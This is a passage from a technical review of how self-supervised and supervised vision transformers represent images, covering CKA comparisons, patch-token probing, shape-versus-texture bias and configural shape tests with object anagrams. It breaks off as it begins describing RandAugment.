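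Park and colleagues also compared the Fourier amplitudes of the features on the token grid. They subtracted the log amplitude at the lowest frequency from the log amplitude at the highest. For a row of four tokens with the values 3, 1, 3, 1, the lowest-frequency amplitude is the sum, 8, and the highest-frequency amplitude is the alternating sum, 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. The measure is ln(4/8) ≈ −0.69.

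By this measure, MoCo v3 had much less high-frequency amplitude than SimMIM, and the amplitude fell further in its last few layers. Park and colleagues concluded that contrastive models rely on broad structure and masked models on fine detail. But the measure is relative, so it can fall even when neighbouring tokens differ as much as before. If a layer adds 2 to all four tokens in the example, they become 5, 3, 5, 3 and the measure falls to ln(4/16) = −1.39. Part of the difference between the models could therefore be another effect of the uniform shift rather than a loss of fine detail in MoCo v3.

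SimMIM's last four layers also reduced the high frequencies, although their attention is local. MAE's later encoder layers did not, except for the last one. MAE's decoder favoured low frequencies, as expected from a network that predicts blurred patches. This fits the earlier evidence that SimMIM's final layers act as a decoder.

Linear probes on each layer are consistent with these measurements. In the early layers, SimMIM's features gave higher ImageNet accuracy than MoCo v3's. MoCo v3's accuracy then rose until the last layer, while SimMIM's peaked earlier and declined. SimMIM's peak accuracy was lower than MoCo v3's.

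### Comparing two networks with CKA

Two networks can store the same information along different directions, so comparing their features number by number is meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which images each network treats as similar. Let X and Y hold the two networks' features, with one row per image. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the similarity of every pair of images, and

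$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is proportional to the sum of K_ij L_ij over all pairs of images when every feature averages zero across the images. CKA is 1 if the two similarity tables, K and L, match up to a constant factor, and 0 if they are unrelated.

High-variance features dominate CKA, so a low value does not prove that two networks contain different information. Four photographs can illustrate this: a dog and a cat on a lawn, and a dog and a cat on a beach. One network outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and another outputs +1 for lawns and −1 for beaches. Their CKA is 0. A third network that outputs both numbers has a CKA of 0.71 with the first. If the third network makes its background number three times as large, the CKA drops to 0.11, even though it still separates dogs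 from cats perfectly.

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes et al., 2023) used CKA to compare ViT-B/16 models trained with MoCo v3, DINO and MAE. MoCo v3 and DINO, the two joint-embedding methods, had very similar features at matching depths until the final three blocks. MAE differed from both, starting in the early layers. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the layers in the other two models, and its remaining three quarters resembled their second half. Within each block, the attention and normalisation layers differed most and the fully connected layers least.

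The team also tested whether masking or architecture could explain the difference. Masked Siamese Networks, which compares views as DINO does but hides patches from one of them, produced features close to those of DINO and MoCo v3, so hiding patches is not enough to produce features like MAE's. Architecture mattered less than the objective. The features of a joint-embedding ViT were more similar to those of a ResNet-50 trained with a joint-embedding method than to those of an MAE ViT.

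Walmer and colleagues, who studied an overlapping set of models, emphasised that reconstruction-based and contrastive models are similar to a non-trivial degree. This is compatible with the account of Shekhar and colleagues, who call MAE dissimilar relative to the very close match between MoCo v3 and DINO. Their maps show groups of MAE layers that correspond to groups of layers in the other models, but at different depths. MAE also has some features with unusually high variance, described below, which could lower its CKA with other models in the same way as the enlarged background number.

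The models' classification accuracy diverged at about the same depth as their features. When Shekhar and colleagues ran a 20-nearest-neighbour classifier after every block, MAE was less accurate than MoCo v3 from the third block onwards. Much of the gap at the final block came from the class token, which accumulated class information in the last blocks of MoCo v3 and DINO but not in MAE. The gap was smaller when the classifier used the average of the patch tokens.

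The ranking was different for object detection. The team froze each network and used COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, to train a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on the network's features. The scores are average precision, where higher is better.

| Frozen model | All objects | Large objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 40.2 | 15.5 |
| DINO without small crops | 30.0 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
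| DINO | 32.6 | 44.1 | 19.9 |

MAE detected small objects better than MoCo v3 and large ones slightly worse, which is consistent with MAE's more local attention. DINO outperformed MAE because it was trained with small crops. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple division into global and local methods, because the small crops are used in a loss on the class token, yet adding them also improved the detection of small objects.

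### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning MAE on ImageNet labels made its features very similar to those of a MoCo v3 model that had not been fine-tuned. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, became the most similar. However, the fully connected layers in the late blocks became less similar.

Fine-tuning also moved class information to the end of the network. Giving a linear probe the class tokens of several layers raised its accuracy on the pretrained MAE, as described below, but made no difference on the fine-tuned MAE because the last layer already contained the necessary information.

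When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for detection, MAE's weakness on large objects disappeared. MAE scored 66.4 on them, compared with 64.8 for MoCo v3 and 62.5 for DINO. MAE's pretrained features may lack the context needed to find large objects, but they are evidently a good starting point for learning to use that context.

### Recognising parts of objects

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) propose in *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* that contrastive learning and masked image modelling both teach the encoder about parts of objects. In contrastive learning, one crop of a dog photograph may show the head and the other the hind legs, but the two outputs have to match. They suggest that the encoder describes the part it receives, and the projection head turns this into a description of the whole object. Masked image modelling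 should also teach the encoder about parts because it predicts one part of an object from another.

Two kinds of test compared the frozen outputs of seven ViT-B models on whole objects and on parts. The retrieval tests involved finding other crops of the same kind of object, or of the same body part, such as a bird's wing. They were scored by average precision, which is high when the correct crops come first in the ranking. In the segmentation tests, a linear layer labelled either objects or their parts in ADE20K, and the results were scored by mIoU.

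| Model | Object retrieval, COCO | Part retrieval, birds | Object segmentation | Part segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (supervised) | 71.2 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 27.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.7 | 50.8 | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| DINO | 38.0 | 48.9 | 34.5 | 28.9 |
| BEiT | 11.7 | 27.9 | 17.8 | 18.6 |
| MAE | 13.8 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| CAE | 46.0 | 58.0 | 32.6 | 28.4 |
| iBOT | 53.2 | 49.3 | 38.3 | 32.2 |

The supervised model was much better at retrieving objects but worse than MoCo v3, DINO, CAE and iBOT at retrieving parts. The projection heads provide the best evidence for the explanation. When Zhu and colleagues used MoCo v3's projected vectors instead of the encoder's output, object retrieval rose from 47.7 to 55.9, while part retrieval fell from 50.8 to 28.4. The same happened with DINO. Because the loss is computed after the projection head, the encoder can still represent parts well even when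 the loss favours whole objects.

The retrieval test crops out the part, enlarges it to fill the whole input and extracts one vector. It therefore measures how well a network represents a picture of a wing, but not how well the wing's patch token represents the wing when the rest of the bird is visible. Part segmentation does test tokens in context, and on that task DeiT, MoCo v3, DINO and CAE differed by less than two points.

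The choice of layer may also put the supervised model at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues used the encoder's output, whereas the supervised model in Walmer and colleagues' tests matched keypoints best at the ninth of 12 layers. The supervised model may well extract information about parts and then discard some of it in the later layers that help predict the label.

MAE and BEiT did poorly on almost every measure, although both predict individual patches. CAE, which has an extra loss that trains it to predict the features of hidden patches as well as their codes, had the best part retrieval score on birds. The wrong patches that MAE retrieved were often similar in colour to the query, so its features seem to depend heavily on appearance. In segmentation, MAE was only one point behind DeiT on parts but 11.6 points behind on the objects those parts belong to.

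### Patch tokens that nearest neighbours cannot use

Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, investigated why MAE's patch-level scores were poor. They labeled each patch in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with its most common class, such as road, car or vegetation. Using only 72 training images, they classified the patches of 30 other images in two ways: by copying the label of the most similar training patch, and with a linear classifier.

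MAE scored only slightly below DINO with the linear classifier, but with the nearest-neighbour classifier it scored 0.058 mIoU, about a quarter of DINO's score. A few features with very high variance caused this drop. In MAE and SimMIM, a few of the 768 features varied enormously and many hardly varied at all, whereas the features in DINO and the supervised model varied by roughly similar amounts.

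A nearest-neighbour classifier can fail on features that a linear classifier can separate without error. Suppose that each patch has two features. The first has a large range and is unrelated to the class, and the second is 1 for fur and −1 for grass. A fur patch at (50, 1) is 40 units from another fur patch at (10, 1) but less than 3 units from a grass patch at (48, −1), so its nearest neighbour is grass. A linear classifier can give the first feature a weight of zero and use only the second.

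When Vanyan and colleagues removed MAE's ten highest-variance features, its nearest-neighbour score rose to 0.170. Removing 200 raised the score to 0.295 and left the linear classifier's performance unchanged. About a quarter of the features thus held nearly all the variance but no information that either classifier needed. The highest-variance features were also largely the same across datasets. Of the top 200 on Cityscapes, 196 were also in the top 200 on ADE20K and 192 were in the top 200 on a set of satellite images.

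MAE's decoder reconstructed images less accurately without these 200 features, so they hold some of the pixel detail that helps lower the training loss. They added almost no information about the scene as a whole. A linear model predicted how much of the image was road, building and vegetation from a single central patch token, explaining 67.6% of the variance with all features and 67.2% without the 200. One token therefore contains a good deal of information about the rest of the image, which makes MAE's patch tokens less local than their loss might suggest.

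Removing the 200 features also helped with finer distinctions. One test involved matching a patch in a slightly altered satellite photograph to the same patch in the original. With all its features, MAE found the right patch only 40% to 50% of the time, even with weak noise, and most of the errors were background patches. Without the 200 features, it outperformed DINOv2 and the supervised model and was behind only DINO. At tracking objects in driving videos, it went from slightly worse than the supervised model to consistently better. The full vectors already contained information that could identify a particular place or object, but the distances between them obscured it.

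The effect of depth also differed between models. The nearest-neighbour scores of DINO and the supervised model rose until about the eighth layer and then levelled off, with a slight drop in the last two layers. DINOv2's scores kept rising through the final layer, and its score for buses rose from 0.059 after the ninth layer to 0.729 after the twelfth.

### Why MAE does poorly under linear probing

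High-variance features explain much of MAE's weakness with nearest neighbours, but they cannot explain its weakness under linear probing, because a linear classifier can ignore them. This second weakness may arise because MAE lacks information about object classes, which fine-tuning then has to add, or because that information is spread over the patch tokens in a way that neither the class token nor a plain average captures.

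The second possibility predicts that a probe will do much better if it can choose which patches to use. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tests this with a compact form of attentive probing. The patch tokens form the columns of a matrix X, and the probe learns several query vectors u_j. Each query produces a set of weights over the patches and a weighted average:

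$$a_j = \text{softmax}(X^{\top}u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

The probe joins the vectors y_j together and passes them to a linear classifier. These are the accuracies on ImageNet for ViT-B/16, with the fine-tuning results taken from the original papers:

| Pretraining | k-NN (%) | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
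| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |

MAE was 9.6 points behind DINO with the linear probe and 2.2 points behind with the attentive probe. Letting the probe select patches therefore closed about three quarters of the gap for MAE, and about half for SimMIM.

A sceptic could object that an attentive probe is more powerful than a linear one and may be computing something that the features do not readily provide. But the same probe raised DINO's accuracy by only half a point, so the extra power does not help every model. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, also obtained a clear improvement with a much weaker probe. It gives each patch one score, computed with a single linear function t, and averages the unchanged tokens under the resulting weights:

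$$s_i = \frac{\exp(t(z_i))}{\sum_j \exp(t(z_j))}, \qquad z_{\text{image}} = \sum_i s_i z_i$$

With a ViT-B, the weighted average adds only 769 trainable parameters to a classifier that has about 769,000. MAE's accuracy was 65.8% with a plain average, 67.8% with the class token and 71.6% with the weighted average. SimMIM, probed at the eighth block as its developers recommend, reached 62.8% with the weighted average and 51.5% with the class token. The two methods were equal for MoCo v3, and the class token was slightly better for DINO. MAE benefited more on tasks with fine distinctions. On a set of 200 bird species, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.9%.

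The class tokens of MoCo v3 and DINO select useful patches, while MAE's does not. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured how selective the class token is by the entropy of its attention to the patches, averaged over all layers. The entropy was 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, out of a maximum of 5.28 for 196 patches. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 153 and 110 patches, respectively.

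However, concentrated attention does not help by itself. Weighting MAE's patch tokens by the most concentrated of its own last-layer attention maps reduced accuracy to 66.3%, probably because that map often misses the object. Weighting them by DINO's attention maps instead gave 70.9%, which shows that MAE's tokens on the main object contain class information that its class token does not collect. The class labels played no part in choosing those weights, so this result also counters the objection about powerful probes.

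Patch tokens also vary with position. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* applied principal component analysis to the patch tokens of eight models. In all six models trained with a masked loss, including iBOT and DINOv3, some of the strongest components distinguished left from right or top from bottom in almost any image. DINO and a supervised model had no such components.

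To detect these components automatically, the study compared real photographs with synthetic noise images. For a given component and grid position, let P be the share of photographs in which the patch token has a positive value on that component, and Q the share of noise images. The score is

$$\text{SI} = \frac{2\,[PQ + (1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2} + \sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}$$

A component that is positive on the left edge for 90% of photographs and 90% of noise images scores 0.91 there, because it hardly responds to what the picture shows, while one that is positive for every photograph and no noise image scores 0. Every masked model had at least two components above 0.75, and the other two models had none. The 0.75 cut-off is fairly low, since a component that is positive for half the images of each kind already scores 0.71, but the average maps of the top components clearly depend on position.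 In most masked models, the highest score per layer fell after the early layers and rose again towards the end, but in MAE it stayed high throughout.

Removing these components from MAE's patch tokens improved ImageNet classification only slightly, from 59.3% to 60.6% accuracy. In this test, each patch voted for a class through its nearest neighbours, and more confident patches had more weight. The gain was larger when CAPI, a masked model that predicts cluster assignments of patch features, was used to find the main object without labels. On one dataset, CAPI's overlap with human outlines rose from 66.1% to 78.1%, while MAE's rose by one point.

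Position is therefore unlikely to explain the linear-probe gap. A linear classifier can ignore these directions, as it can the high-variance features. A component that depends only on position also adds the same amount to the average token of every image, so it cannot make two images harder to tell apart.

The same experiments provide stronger evidence that class information is spread over patches. After the correction, nearest neighbours applied to the average of MAE's patch tokens gave 47.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for weighted patch votes. Both methods use the same corrected tokens, and neither trains a classifier. Voting does better because it can rely on the patches that are easiest to recognise, whereas averaging mixes them with background such as lawn and sky.

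Some of the gap has other causes. Shekhar and colleagues found that part of the missing information was in earlier layers. A linear probe on MAE's last class token reached 67.7% accuracy, and one on the class tokens from all layers reached 70.1%. Using all layers slightly reduced accuracy for DINO and MoCo v3. A three-layer probe, which can use nonlinear combinations of features, raised MAE's accuracy by 1.3 points with the last class token alone.

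They also trained a generative model to recreate photographs from the class token. From DINO or MoCo v3 features, the model produced some animals facing left and some facing right, so those features did not encode the direction. From MAE features, it always kept the original direction. A classifier using MAE features must therefore learn from labelled examples that a dog facing left and a dog facing right belong to the same class, which makes its task harder even if no information is missing.

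For MAE, then, most of the class information that a linear probe misses is present in the frozen patch tokens. There is less evidence of this for BEiT, whose accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests rose only from 41.8% with a linear probe to 51.9% with an attentive one. BEiT's last layers convert features into codes, and an attentive probe cannot reverse that conversion by choosing which patches to use.

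In the attentive-probing study, the improvement over a linear probe also shrank with model size, from 17.2 points for an MAE ViT-S to 7.9 for ViT-B and 3.3 for ViT-L. Larger MAE models collect more of the class information in the class token, even though the training loss does not require this.

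## Tests on altered images: texture, shape and the arrangement of parts

A probe can show that a network's features encode the class of an image, but not which visual cues the network used to identify it. A network might recognise a dog on a lawn by its outline, its fur or the grass around it. To separate these cues, researchers change one of them and record how the network's answer changes.

### Shape against texture

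Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2018. A style-transfer program repaints a picture of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. The standard set has 1,200 of these cue-conflict images, with shapes and textures from 16 everyday categories. The network's answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

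$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a network classifies 300 images by shape, 600 by texture and another 300 by neither, its shape bias is 300/900, or 0.33. According to Doshi and colleagues, people classify by shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 classifies by texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

Geirhos and colleagues also made Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each image repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helps predict the label. Some later papers use the same name for the cue-conflict images.

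The first tests of vision transformers used supervised models. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than a ResNet pretrained on the same data. However, when they compared which wrong category each network chose, the ResNet's mistakes were more like those of people. These results are compatible because shape bias excludes images where the answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. Fine-tuning on images with blur, noise, colour distortion and other changes raised the shape bias of both architectures, so shape bias depends on training as well as architecture.

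Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, also found a higher shape bias in a small DeiT than in a ResNet-50 of similar size. When they trained the DeiT on Stylized ImageNet, its shape bias reached the human level, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 52.5%. To avoid this loss, they added a "shape token" next to the class token and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images.

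| Model and training | Token used for the answer | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, stylised images | Class | 40.5 | 0.87 |
| DeiT-Tiny with shape teacher | Class | 71.8 | 0.35 |
| DeiT-Tiny with shape teacher | Shape | 63.4 | 0.44 |
| DeiT-Small, stylised images | Class | 52.5 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-Small with shape teacher | Class | 75.3 | 0.39 |
| DeiT-Small with shape teacher | Shape | 67.7 | 0.47 |

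The two tokens draw on the same patch tokens but produce classifications with different shape biases. Shape bias is therefore partly a property of the readout, and a single value cannot describe everything a network's features contain. But the difference is modest. Even with the shape token, classifications matched texture more often than shape, and using it lowered accuracy by about eight points.

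### Contrastive and masked models

Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on MoCo v3 and SimMIM, using a linear classifier on each frozen ViT-B/16. MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised ViT did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

In a second test, they added random noise to ImageNet photographs, limited to one narrow band of frequencies at a time, and measured the drop in accuracy. High-frequency noise damages fine detail and leaves broad outlines mostly intact. It reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. Each band was 0.1π wide, on a scale where π is a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. A pattern at 0.1π repeats every 20 pixels, so most of the bands contain detail finer than a 16-pixel patch. The noise test can therefore detect a dependence on texture inside patches, which a Fourier analysis of the token grid cannot resolve. (Other studies filter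 out a range of frequencies instead of adding noise to it.)

Both tests support the view that contrastive models rely more on shape and masked models more on texture. The loss may not be the only cause, because MoCo v3 trains on blurred crops and SimMIM does not. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) attributes contrastive models' shape preference to training that matches images despite texture changes such as blurring. Training a contrastive model without blur and colour changes would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

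A linear classifier on SimMIM's last layer misses much of the class information in the network, so the first comparison partly measures which cues are easy to read from that layer. Park and colleagues repeated the tests after fine-tuning both networks on ImageNet. MoCo v3 still relied more on shape and SimMIM more on texture, but the gap was much smaller. Pretraining evidently still affects which cues a network uses after fine-tuning, but less than the linear probes suggest.

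### Higher shape bias without better shape recognition

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Suppose the network that named 300 shapes and 600 textures still names 300 shapes but now names only 100 textures, and gives an unrelated answer for the other 800 images. Its shape bias rises from 0.33 to 0.75.

*Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (2024), an earlier study by members of Doshi's team, found that an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) with random weights had a shape bias of 0.466, higher than a trained ResNet-50 usually gets. Yet it identified the shape correctly in only 5.75% of images, about the rate expected from random guessing among 16 categories. A network that guesses at random will match the shape about as often as the texture, which gives a shape bias near 0.5.

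The team therefore proposed a corrected score that also depends on the share of all images in which the network names the shape:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}$$

For the random AlexNet, this gives √(0.466 × 0.0575), or 0.164. The correction penalises networks that recognise few shapes, but a network can still score higher by recognising fewer textures. In the example with 300 shape answers, losing the textures raises the corrected score from 0.29 to 0.43. Across more than 100 trained models, the study found that weaker texture recognition contributed at least as much to increases in shape bias as better shape recognition did. No model named the correct shape in more than 52.5% of images.

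Doshi and colleagues tested the corrected score on cue-conflict images after removing the conflicting texture from the background. The objects kept the same shapes and textures, yet the score rose substantially across 86 models. The gain for ordinary networks was about as large as that from training on stylised images. A network can therefore appear more shape-based simply because the image contains less conflicting texture.

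Shape bias also does not test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Naseer and colleagues cut images into squares and shuffled the squares. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, even though they had a higher shape bias. If shape bias measured sensitivity to the overall arrangement, we would expect shuffling to harm the DeiT models more.

Studies also disagree about how strongly networks prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), whose title contradicts that of Geirhos and colleagues' paper, suppresses individual cues instead of putting them in conflict. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that more accurate models used both shape and texture more, which a score that treats the two as alternatives cannot show.

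### Pictures made from the same pieces

The object anagrams of Doshi and colleagues avoid the competition between shape and texture. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. The pairs come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At every step, the model predicts the noise once for each order of the pieces, with a different animal in each prompt. The program then rearranges the pieces of the second prediction into the first order and combines the two predictions. After many steps, the pieces show one animal in the first order and the other animal in the second.

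The test uses nine animals and 72 pairs. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of the N pairs in which the model f names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Independent random guesses would be correct for both images in 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of pairs, or 1.2%. A classifier that ignored the order of the pieces would score zero, because it would give both images the same answer and the two images never show the same animal. Losing the ability to recognise texture cannot raise the score.

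The match between the two images is slightly inexact because each picture is 256 pixels wide and the networks receive only the central 224, so pieces at the edge lose a 16-pixel strip. This is unlikely to explain large differences between models, since every model receives the same crops.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained models, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. The table lists some of the scores and the classifier used for each model.

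| Model | Training | Classifier | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | Its own | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | Its own | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised | Linear classifier supplied with the model | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | Comparison with text descriptions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images and captions | Fine-tuned ImageNet classifier | 77.8 |

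Requiring models to name both animals makes the differences look larger than they would on single images. If a model's errors on the two images were independent, a CSS of 23.6% would correspond to 49% accuracy on single images, and 77.8% would correspond to 88%. With only 72 pairs, each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points, so the team repeated the test with 1,440 pairs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99.

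Networks probably do not solve the anagrams from the new edges that form where two pieces meet, because the BagNets scored very low even though the 33-pixel windows of the largest version can cover such a join. The images may also be unfamiliar to networks trained on photographs, since the diffusion model drew every animal in black paint on a grey background. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with poor scores could classify single anagram images.

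CSS and corrected shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. Three methods raised shape bias but had little or no effect on CSS: training on stylised images, adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. CSS was also more strongly correlated than shape bias with reliance on the foreground object over the background (0.76 compared with 0.32) and with robustness to noise (0.81 compared with 0.62).

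The evidence on masked models is much more limited. The 86 models include two sizes of BEiT and five sizes of Hiera-MAE, a transformer that shrinks its token grid in stages, but no plain MAE ViT. Doshi and colleagues show the BEiT and Hiera-MAE scores only in a bar chart, without values. They tested both families using fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers, after BEiT had trained on ImageNet-22K and then on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on labels can greatly change a masked model's features, as Shekhar and colleagues found for MAE, so these scores are weak evidence about what masked pretraining alone produces.

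The team also compared images' feature vectors directly, without a classifier. They used 60 pairs each of images with the same pieces but different animals, images with the same animal but different pieces, and images that shared neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, images with the same pieces were the most similar. The effect of the animal appeared just after the middle of the network, and by the last layers images of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than a shared animal at every depth. Across the models, a higher CSS went with a stronger effect of the animal in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and a weaker effect of the pieces (−0.70). The differences in CSS are therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of classifier.

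### Limiting attention to near or far patches

To find out where a network combines the pieces, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14 one layer at a time, without retraining the network. The model divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In the "attend inside" condition, each patch token could attend only to patches within one or two steps along the rows and columns. In the "attend outside" condition, it could attend only to patches beyond that radius. The class token could always attend to everything.

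In DINOv2, restricting attention to near patches in the middle layers greatly reduced CSS and changed the final class token, while the same restriction had less effect in early and late layers. Restricting attention to far patches had little or no effect in any layer. In the supervised ViT-B/16, which has a low CSS, restricting attention to near patches had less effect than in DINOv2. The researchers conclude that attention beyond two patches is both necessary and sufficient for DINOv2's score.

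The evidence is stronger for "necessary" than for "sufficient". Away from the image border, a radius of two steps contains 13 of the 256 patches, including the token's own, so the "inside" condition blocks about 95% of the patches and the "outside" condition only about 5%. The outside condition also changes just one layer, so a token can still collect information from its neighbours in all the others. And "far" begins only three patches (42 pixels) away, less than the width of one anagram piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs more than each token's immediate surroundings, but not how much of the image it needs.

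The weak effect in late layers is also partly a result of the design, because the restriction changes only the patch tokens. In the last layer, the class token collects information from the patch tokens as they enter the layer, before the restriction changes them, so its final value stays the same. In the layers just before that, the altered patch tokens have few remaining layers in which to affect the class token.

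Early layers raise a different problem, because later layers may repair damage done there. To test this, the team blocked long-range attention in four sizes of DINOv2, either in every layer up to a chosen depth or in every layer after it, and measured how similar the final class token remained to the original. The similarity fell most when the blocked layers included the middle ones, and the later layers did not recover what was lost. This is better evidence that the middle layers matter more than the early ones.

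In the original DINO, attention distance is lowest around layers 3 to 6, and the last layers have only long-range heads. If DINOv2 has a similar pattern, this result means that long-range attention affects the model's answer most at depths where it is not especially common, and attention distance alone would not have identified those layers.

A follow-up by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), *When Models See Wholes*, separated each token's information about position from its information about content. In models with a high CSS, the layout of the positions remained intact into deeper layers, while the content of each token changed to reflect distant parts of the image. Removing this influence of context in the middle layers made CSS collapse. A network apparently needs both kinds of information to tell a wolf from an elephant made of the same pieces.

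### Is the training objective the cause?

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to objectives that require a model to relate parts of an image to the whole. DINOv2 learns to match small crops to large ones, and language-aligned models such as SigLIP learn to match an image, often cropped, to a caption for the whole scene. Doshi and colleagues describe MAE's pixel prediction as insufficient on its own.

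DINOv2 best supports this view. It reaches 61.1% without labels or captions during pretraining, so neither is necessary for a fairly high score. But DINOv2 also predicts a teacher's features for hidden patches, as iBOT does, so we can't attribute its score to matching crops alone. The original DINO and MoCo v3 would be better tests, but neither is among the 86 models.

The study's own results on position encoding show that the objective is not the only important factor. All the models in this table are supervised ViT-B/16 networks:

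| Position encoding | CSS (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned vector for each place (standard) | 23.6 |
| Relative positions | 38.9 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 51.4 |
| Rotary and learned vectors | 51.4 |
| Mixed rotary | 48.6 |
| Mixed rotary and learned vectors | 52.8 |

Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score between two patches depends on their relative positions. The best version scored 29 points higher than the standard model, whereas DINOv2-B/14 scored 37.5 points higher. If the training recipes were otherwise similar, changing how the network represents position can produce a difference almost as large as the one Doshi and colleagues attribute mainly to the objective. Supervised training does not in itself prevent a transformer from using the arrangement of parts.

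The models also differ in training data and use of language. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model learned from different images and targets. Other studies show that such factors can affect shape bias, though they did not measure CSS. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) found that processing training images to imitate the development of human sight substantially raised shape bias across several architectures and datasets. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance to supervised training shifted models from texture towards shape.

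The classifiers also differ. SigLIP compares images with text descriptions, while the supervised ViT uses a classifier fitted to ImageNet photographs, in which texture is a useful cue. Some of the gap could therefore come from the supervised classifier's reliance on texture rather than from missing shape information in the ViT's features. Comparing feature vectors directly reduces this problem, but the models still differ in data, size and architecture. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to train the same transformer on the same images with different losses, then fit the same type of classifier to each.

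*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closer to comparing models through a common readout. It trained probes on 25 transformers, including MAE, BEiT, DINO and DINOv3, to test how they use shape to separate objects from backgrounds. Many of the models were highly accurate on both natural and artificially textured images. Useful shape information therefore appears fairly common in vision transformers, including some that may not depend on it to classify photographs.

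## Training experiments that change the augmentation

The models compared so far differ in augmentation as well as in loss. MoCo v3 trains on blurred and recoloured crops, MAE on plain ones, and most supervised vision transformers on blends of two photographs. To measure how much augmentation contributes, researchers have trained the same network several times, changing only the augmentation. In supervised training, the choice of augmentation affects whether a network copes better with coarse or fine content. In self-supervised training, its effect depends on the loss and the amount of data.

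### Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment

Mixup blends two photographs, A and B, pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If A shows a dog, B shows a cat and λ is 0.7, the label is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", and the loss is −0.7 log p(dog) − 0.3 log p(cat). The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs exactly 0.7 and 0.3. A network that detects only the dog, and outputs 0.99 and 0.01, has a loss of 1.39. Training therefore rewards detecting both animals and estimating their shares.

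CutMix uses the same label formula but pastes a rectangle from one photograph into the other:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B$$

The mask M is 1 where the pixel comes from A and 0 where it comes from B, and λ is the share of pixels from A. When λ is 0.7, the cat photograph (B) fills 30% of the image. In a 224 × 224 image, a square of that area is about 123 pixels wide. Its borders rarely line up with the patch grid, so about 30 of the 196 patches typically contain pixels from both photographs.

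RandAugment alters a single image and keeps its label:

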